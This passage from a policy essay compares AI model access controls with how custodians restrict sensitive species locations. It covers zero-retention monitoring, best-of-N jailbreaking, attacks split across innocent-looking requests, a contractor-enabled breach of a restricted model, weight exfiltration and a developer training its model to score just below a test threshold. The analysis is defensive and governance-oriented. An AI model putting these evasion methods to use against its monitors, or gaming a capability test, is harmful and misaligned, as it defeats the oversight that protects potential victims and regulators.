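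### Customers who want nothing logged

Many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their requests, which may contain medical records, confidential plans or unreleased code. Under zero data retention, the AI company keeps neither the request nor the answer after processing. Security teams have a particularly good reason to want this, because a log of their work could list flaws they haven't yet fixed. Such a log would be as useful to a hacker as a database of exact orchid locations is to a thief.

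Without any record of earlier requests, though, a developer has to judge each one alone. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Suppose a filter independently blocks 99 per cent of them. An attacker who sends 300 has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success:

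1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the developer suspends the account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The developer only needs to count the blocked requests, not keep their text.

An attack is harder to detect when every request looks innocent. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then ask in another about remote access or which security tools can detect an intruder. A defender could ask either question, but together they might suggest a planned attack.

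Anthropic responded by requiring business customers who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still considered the rule essential for catching attacks spread over several requests, though an attacker who waited more than 30 days between steps might still have escaped notice.

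The rule also covered customers who reached the models through other companies' clouds, because Anthropic's policies for these models apply wherever customers use them. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, enforced the rule automatically. If a customer had not turned on data sharing, the service listed Fable 5 as unavailable and blocked requests to it.

OpenAI did not follow, and in August its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's requests and answers stay on the customer's own computers, or are encrypted on OpenAI's with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across the requests and answers. If it finds possible misuse, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content to dispute it.

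This arrangement protects an honest company's secrets and may still catch a rogue employee. It works less well when the company itself is the attacker, because the company holds the evidence. OpenAI could suspend the account based on the alert but couldn't read the requests to check whether the alert was wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* also pointed out that outsiders couldn't yet check OpenAI's central claim, because OpenAI had not published the technical details.

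By early September, Anthropic was backing away from its data retention requirement. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that business customers had complained that they couldn't use the most capable models with sensitive information. Anthropic announced a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would eventually offer the privacy of zero retention. Companies would keep the data themselves or with certain cloud providers. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models without Anthropic keeping any data.

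Anthropic had called the rule essential in August, but within weeks it no longer applied. A developer risks losing customers if it monitors them more closely than its rivals do, so voluntary monitoring may settle at whatever level the least demanding major developer requires. A custodian of species records seldom has this problem, because researchers often can't get the records from anyone else.

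OpenAI has been stricter with its strongest cyber model. In April, eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense* reported that the company might limit permissive models where it had less visibility, including under zero retention. A customer who wants GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention now has to set up Private Safety Processing first. Daybreak approval does not include zero retention by default.

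### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Anthropic hosted Claude Mythos Preview and initially gave access to only about 40 organisations, but outsiders reportedly got in on the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes what happened, based on Bloomberg's reporting. The group met in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and clues from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was online. The Mercor leak had revealed some of Anthropic's usual practices.

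The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly used it regularly, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. The company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

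Hosting limited the damage because the reported breach let the group use the model but didn't give them a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it identified them. But a developer can only cut off users it notices, and an unauthorised group that used the model for ordinary work would be hard to tell apart from legitimate users.

Anthropic also could not have prevented the breach by vetting all 40 organisations perfectly, because the group came in through a contractor. Conservationists have to protect a wild orchid by keeping its location secret, but a developer can require separate permission for each model. If the contractor's account had worked only for the models the contractor needed, guessing the model's location would probably not have given the group access.

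David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". A simple calculation supports him. If 2,000 people have accounts, and each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling into the wrong hands in a given year, the chance of at least one such failure is 86 per cent:

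1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access. That is speculation, since a chat group getting in with a contractor's help doesn't prove that a foreign government had the same opportunity.

### Keeping the weights from leaving

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can no longer log requests, refuse them or close the account. A stolen hacking model may give attackers less of an advantage over time, as defenders fix the flaws it can find and open-weight models catch up. A stolen model that helps with biological weapons could remain dangerous for much longer.

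Weights are easier to guard than coordinates in one respect, because the files are much larger. A file of 1,000 orchid sites takes up perhaps 20 kilobytes and fits in an email. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take more than six hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the computers holding the weights to 10 megabits per second, copying would take about 26 days, giving its staff time to notice. A busy public service needs far more capacity than that to send its answers, so the limit would work best on computers that only store the weights.

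The best-known standard for protecting model weights is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND that Bloomfield and colleagues cite. It describes five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable attacker, from amateurs at the lowest level to the most capable governments at the highest. Specifying a level is more useful than calling weights "secure", because a system that keeps out criminals may not keep out a state.

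Developers also need to guard against their own staff and suppliers. VPNCentral's *OpenAI releases five-point plan to strengthen AI-powered cyber defense* summarises OpenAI's planned measures, which include tighter access controls, separation of sensitive systems, monitoring, and protection against insiders and compromised suppliers. These aims are sensible, but a list of measures isn't enough to determine what level of attacker they would stop.

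Leading developers are vulnerable to intruders. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. Access to a company's network does not necessarily give intruders its model weights, especially if the weights are on separate systems. Still, a small team's success is a poor sign for a company that must also defend itself against governments.

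Some outsiders need more than ordinary hosted access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines what access independent testers should receive. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets testers study the model's full internal workings and train it further.

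Deeper access makes dangerous abilities easier to find, but it also creates risks. Word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and a dishonest tester could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person needs, and a record of every action. A developer can also offer testers specialised tools on its own computers so that they can study the model's internals without receiving its weights, much as an ecologist's code can be run where the data is held.

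A developer that gives approved users a model's weights has to rely on a licence, as a species custodian does. Anyone can use a hosted version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. Commercial interests also influence such arrangements, so the stricter rule for downloads isn't purely a safety measure.

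For riskier biological models, Carter and Butchello recommend a signed licence instead of a click-through one, with clauses that forbid removing safeguards. They found no standard licences for such models. Developers could publish template agreements, as NatureServe does, with expiry dates and duties to destroy copies, though these clauses would be just as hard to enforce. Carter and Butchello also suggest letting users work with the weights in a protected environment that prevents downloading. This would work better for weights than for orchid locations, because nobody can copy trillions of numbers from a screen by hand.

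### Pathogen data and the models that learn from it

Restricted biological training data is the closest AI counterpart to a file of exact species locations. One laboratory may hold new measurements of how mutations change a virus, and another may ask for them. Once the first laboratory sends the file, it can't get the measurements back. They also don't become outdated the way a parrot sighting does when the bird moves.

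For less dangerous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would let researchers take copies but add ways to trace them. One way is to hide a mark in each copy of a genetic sequence. Genes specify proteins in three-letter units, and different units can specify the same building block. A provider could choose between equivalent units differently for each recipient, and 20 two-way choices would distinguish about a million copies. But translating the sequence into its protein would erase the mark, because every version gives the same protein. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a mark intact through editing or laboratory work.

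The Biosecurity Data Level proposal would place data at its two highest levels in trusted research environments. Each environment would store only what a project needs and, where possible, summaries instead of the sequences themselves. Reviewers would check outgoing results for dangerous sequences or laboratory instructions as well as private information. This goes further than the EcoCommons workspace, because it controls what users learn from the data as well as whether they can download the file.

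Training an AI model inside such an environment creates a new custody problem. The original data never leaves, but the model's weights retain some of the information in it. The model may also have memorised particular records, which a user could later extract with the right requests. Deleting the training file doesn't remove this information from the model. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore ban researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data, and require measures to prevent users from extracting the data itself.

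Hosting the finished model inside the environment would let approved researchers use it without taking the weights. They would still receive its answers, so the host would have to monitor their requests, as OpenAI does with cyber tools. The restriction, which began with a fixed dataset, would then apply to a system that can produce new information.

The data still needs protection when a developer has left it out of a model's training data. Maiwald and colleagues could cheaply undo their filter only because they had the sequences it had removed. Bloomfield and colleagues reason that securing new hazardous data could therefore make releasing models openly safer.

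Custody of this kind is expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues note that existing research environments have worked well for health data but not yet for training very large AI models, which would need special computing clusters or partnerships with cloud companies. They want the US Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Without it, a laboratory that can't afford secure custody might have to give up the work or share the file by email.

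A species-data licence may require an ecologist to destroy the data when a project ends. A licence for pathogen data would need to extend that requirement to every model trained on the data, every copy of those models, and any later model trained on their outputs.

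## Who makes access decisions and who can review them

Licences and logins only carry out decisions already made about who gets access. In the species system, many separate custodians make those decisions, and published rules and information law limit what some of them can refuse. An AI developer usually decides alone, though in 2026 the US government began to take part under rules it has kept secret.

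### Custodians and the limits on them

GBIF pools billions of records but lets data providers decide who can access the restricted ones. Chapman reports that the experts GBIF consulted wanted this arrangement, with GBIF offering guidance and perhaps a login method. Under the Australian Government Department of the Environment's *Sensitive Ecological Data Access and Management Policy* (2016), decisions should similarly be "made closest to source", so whoever holds a dataset judges whether it is sensitive. One of the policy's worked examples is King's lomatia, a Tasmanian shrub. The state agency that holds the records asked that they not be released, so the example gives no coordinates and names only the foothills where the shrub grows.

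Australia's national framework for restricted species data does not change this arrangement. According to ARDC, the framework is not legally binding and supports custodians' control over their own data. A state can therefore disregard any principle it disagrees with.

The people closest to a species usually know most about it, which is a good reason to let them decide, but they also have interests of their own. Under the 2016 policy, custodians are to manage any legal or reputational risk to the department from releasing data. Officials may be blamed if thieves rob a site they disclosed, but people are unlikely to trace the bulldozing of an orchid to an official's refusal to share its location. Scientists may also favour insiders. Chapman cites a study in which Frank and colleagues interviewed 62 archaeologists and zoologists, who would generally restrict public access to their data but keep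 it open to colleagues.

Chapman's guide and the federal policy both presume that data should be released. The policy also requires decisions to restrict data to be "justifiable, consistent and repeatable", requires the reasons to be available to every user, and treats withholding a whole dataset as a last resort. New South Wales and Britain's NBN publish their lists of sensitive species with reasons. A botanist who is denied an orchid's location can therefore still find out why an agency restricted it and challenge the decision.

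In Britain, different bodies classify species and approve requesters. The National Biodiversity Network's sensitive species policy (2019) makes each country's official nature agency, such as Natural England, responsible for its list of sensitive species. Organisations that supply data can request a change if they have evidence, but the agencies make the final decision. The policy does not mention the expert panel proposed in an earlier draft. The suppliers decide who may see the exact locations.

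British law adds an outside check. The Environmental Information Regulations give the public a right to environmental information that public authorities hold, except where its release would harm the environment. According to the National Biodiversity Network's *Sensitive data*, public authorities adopted the network's criteria to help them apply the regulations. The criteria require evidence that harm is probable, which the 2019 policy describes as a stricter test than the one in Britain's general freedom of information law. For example, a lingering fear of egg collecting is unlikely to justify secrecy in a place where the practice was once common but has practically died out. Someone whose request fails can ask the authority to reconsider, then complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and finally appeal to a tribunal.

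New South Wales has a blanket rule instead. Chapman reports that the exact locations of sensitive species are exempt from freedom of information requests there, so a dissatisfied requester has to challenge the species' place on the list. This rule costs the state less and protects better against a persistent poacher, but it means officials don't have to defend each refusal.

Even the British law provides little way to review decisions about who gets access. It treats a disclosure to one person as a disclosure to everybody, so a tribunal can decide whether a location should be public but not whether a particular ecologist should have private access to it. It also doesn't cover most charities and recording societies. On the NBN Atlas, a supplier can grant access "if they are happy to do so" and can refuse without giving a reason.

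### Who else has a claim over the data

A custodian's authority normally comes from holding the file. The Australian framework also includes the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under "authority to control", an Indigenous community should have a say over data about its land even when a museum or university stores it.

This could change a decision. If an ecologist found a night parrot on Indigenous land, the ecologist's university might want to share the site with other researchers, while the community might not want birdwatchers coming onto its land. BirdLife Australia already counts trespass on Indigenous protected areas among its reasons for blurring a location. But because the framework isn't binding, the community's influence depends on whether the custodian is willing to listen.

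AI developers have no equivalent principle. If attackers could use a restricted model to disable a hospital, the hospital has a great deal at stake in who gets access, but it has no recognised say in the decision.

### What scattered authority costs

About 45 per cent of Australia's biodiversity data is withheld or restricted, and ARDC calls the lack of access a significant impediment to analysis. Some restriction is unavoidable, but dividing authority among many bodies makes it harder to get even the data that custodians are willing to share. In 2022 every state and territory managed its own dataset on threatened species, which made a national plan for those species "very challenging", according to the Atlas of Living Australia (2022). According to another Atlas page, on improving access to sensitive species data, requests took a long time and people didn't always know whom to ask.

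ARDC reports that after the 2019–20 bushfires, recovery planners could see only obscured records in the national atlas. A 0.1-degree cell can easily contain both burnt and untouched forest, so an obscured record can't show whether a population was in the fire.

Fire crews have even less time. They may have to choose within hours where to bulldoze a firebreak, and can destroy a rare plant that nobody told them about. The 2016 policy suggests that custodians who keep a small population's location from the public consider sharing it with state agencies or local councils. A crew can then ask the council instead of having to find the custodian during a fire.

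Dividing authority among custodians also has a benefit, because a careless or corrupt custodian can expose only its own records. Requesters know whom to ask when one organisation controls all the records, but that organisation's mistakes affect everyone.

### One company with four jobs

An AI developer usually classifies the capability, sells access to it, vets the buyer and holds the model. A developer that classifies a model as dangerous may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, whereas a nature agency loses no sales when it lists a falcon as sensitive. The developer also has a financial reason to approve large customers and to hesitate before suspending one. Anthropic's retreat from its data retention rule after business customers complained shows how strong commercial pressure can be.

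Developers also have commercial reasons to restrict access too much. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" is good advertising for its developer. Restricted access lets a developer reward its partners, and could give it a respectable excuse for refusing a competitor or a critic. A few hours of careful vetting could cost as much as the $2,400 a year that a researcher paying $200 a month brings in, and one mistaken approval could become a scandal.

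Together these incentives would make a developer too lenient with large customers and too strict with small ones, though nobody has published the figures needed to test this prediction. But developers also have reason to be careful with large customers, since a disaster traced to one would damage the developer too.

University laboratories have a different problem because promotion committees reward publications, open code and open weights, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). The paper is by a University of Virginia academic who sits on these committees and admires Carter and Butchello's framework for biological tools. The academic says it took years to persuade committees to value open-source software, and expects most of them to give little credit for a managed-access release. A young biologist who vets users would do extra work for little career benefit, and the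 laboratory would have to pay to host the model for years.

Universities could fix part of this by counting managed releases in promotion decisions, and funders could pay for hosting. If requests had permanent identifiers, like those the Australian service issues, a biologist could also show a committee how many research projects had used a restricted tool.

### The US government's part in 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing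 it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on supplying technology to foreigners, against Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and restored them on 1 July, as Conner (2026) recounts in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. The whole public lost access, although the Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

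On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The wider launch was cleared around 8 July, according to Axios, which Conner quotes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July, a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

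Officials completed the framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Under the terms Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), developers would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them, and officials from several parts of the administration would take part in reviews. Large companies saw the document at the White House, but Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

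Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government reached an agreement with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of withheld records. One is the seven-page framework itself, and another 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared. The government said it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers nominate their customers and officials approve them.

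Some of this secrecy is defensible. A list of companies with early access would show hackers whom to attack, and a developer that knew the classified test could train its model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason explains why a company can't find out how to apply or what to do if officials turn it down. New South Wales publishes the rules under which it hides where the Wollemi pine grows.

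The framework would also be difficult to challenge in court. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully impose licensing without a statute and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. But OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no licensing order to strike down. The executive order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

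Conner mainly fears political abuse, such as officials secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other's. He accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action arbitrary and links it to the administration's feud with Anthropic, but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. These critics mostly object to how the government used its power. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) focuses more on the restrictions themselves, warning that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

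The European Union's AI Act is public. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that Toh and Jain call authoritative but coarse. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act mainly regulates developers and doesn't specify which customers may use a dangerous capability. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, largely by agreement with their developers. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the American framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A British or French hospital's access may therefore depend on an American decision that its own government can't review.

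| | Sensitive species in Britain | Typical AI developer | US framework, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to restrict | Each country's nature agency | The developer | The director of the NSA |
| Who approves users | The organisation that supplied the record | The developer | The developer and the government |
| Are the criteria public? | Yes for species, rarely for users | Partly | No |
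| Where can a refused applicant appeal? | Information Commissioner and tribunal, if a public authority refused | Usually nowhere outside the company | No published route |

### An independent committee

Toh and Jain compare three bodies that could decide how tightly to restrict a model. Developers can act quickly, but nobody verifies their judgement. Regulators have authority but move slowly. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that uses published tests and criteria. Such a body could also review decisions about users. It would earn nothing from approvals and could hold a bank and a lone researcher to the same standard.

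Speed is the main difficulty, since a committee that took two months to decide each application would use up much of the head start that a restriction gives defenders. The committee could instead write the rules, decide only the hardest cases itself, and leave the rest to the developer, whose decisions it would check by random sample.

The committee would also need money and access to secrets. If developers paid it and could switch to another committee, it would have a reason to please them. If the government paid, officials could put pressure on it, which is a serious worry after the events of 2026. A fixed levy on all large developers would be safer, provided none of them could choose the members. Members would have to see confidential tests and customer details, so the committee would become a target for spies.

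### Credentials that several developers accept

An applicant who passes one developer's checks currently has to start again with the next. With a shared credential, one body would verify the person and several developers would accept the result. This would save honest applicants time and help small laboratories that can't afford to vet anyone. If one developer caught a user attacking a hospital, the others could find out at once.

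A shared check also changes what a liar can gain. Suppose four developers each let through 10 per cent of malicious applicants, and their mistakes are independent. A liar who applies to all four has a 34 per cent chance of fooling at least one:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

If the developers share one equally good check, the chance falls to 10 per cent, but a liar who passes gets all four models. The average number of developers fooled is 0.4 in both cases. Sharing is therefore better if one strong model is enough for an attack, but its advantage shrinks if the attacker needs several. The developers could also pool their money to pay for a better check.

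The same concentration also makes mistaken refusals worse for honest applicants. Someone refused by one developer can now try another, but a shared system would shut them out everywhere. The Australian request service is a possible model for a compromise, since its custodians share a form but decide separately. Developers could share proof of identity and employment, which rarely depends on the AI model requested, and each judge the applicant's purpose separately.

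### Published refusal figures

Publishing statistics on access decisions would be the easiest reform. A developer could report how many people applied, how many it approved or refused, how long applicants waited, and how the results varied by country and type of employer. These figures would not name customers, so the US government's reason for withholding its partner list would not apply to them.

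Refusal rates are easy to misread, though. If a developer refused 10 per cent of American applicants and 40 per cent of African ones, the developer might be biased, or the African applicants might have had fewer of the required documents. Either way, the gap would give an outside reviewer reason to re-examine a sample of the applications. A developer could also lower its refusal rates by discouraging weak applicants from applying or by leaving them waiting indefinitely, so it should count unfinished applications too.

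Developers who published only refusal figures would be under pressure to approve more people. They should also report how many approved accounts they later suspended for misuse, and whether they treated large customers' accounts the same as small customers'. These figures would still omit undetected misuse.

### Appeals

An appeal gives a refused applicant a second chance and forces the developer to have a reason for its decision. Without an appeal, a simple mistake, such as confusing two people with the same name, may be hard to correct.

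Appeals also let in some malicious applicants. In the earlier invented example, the checks refused 99 honest applicants and nine malicious ones, and let one malicious applicant through. If all 108 appealed to a reviewer who judged 90 per cent of cases correctly, about 89 honest applicants and one malicious applicant would gain access, roughly doubling the number of malicious applicants approved. That trade-off is good for routine security work, but it could be terrible for a model that helps with pathogens.

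Explaining a refusal creates a similar problem, because a liar can use the explanation to prepare a better application. A developer could state which part of the application failed, such as proof of employment, without revealing exactly how it checks. A person who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal, and the applicant should be able to appeal a second refusal to someone outside the company, as in Britain's system for environmental information. For the most dangerous capabilities, a successful appellant could start with a small allowance, like the virologist in Uganda.
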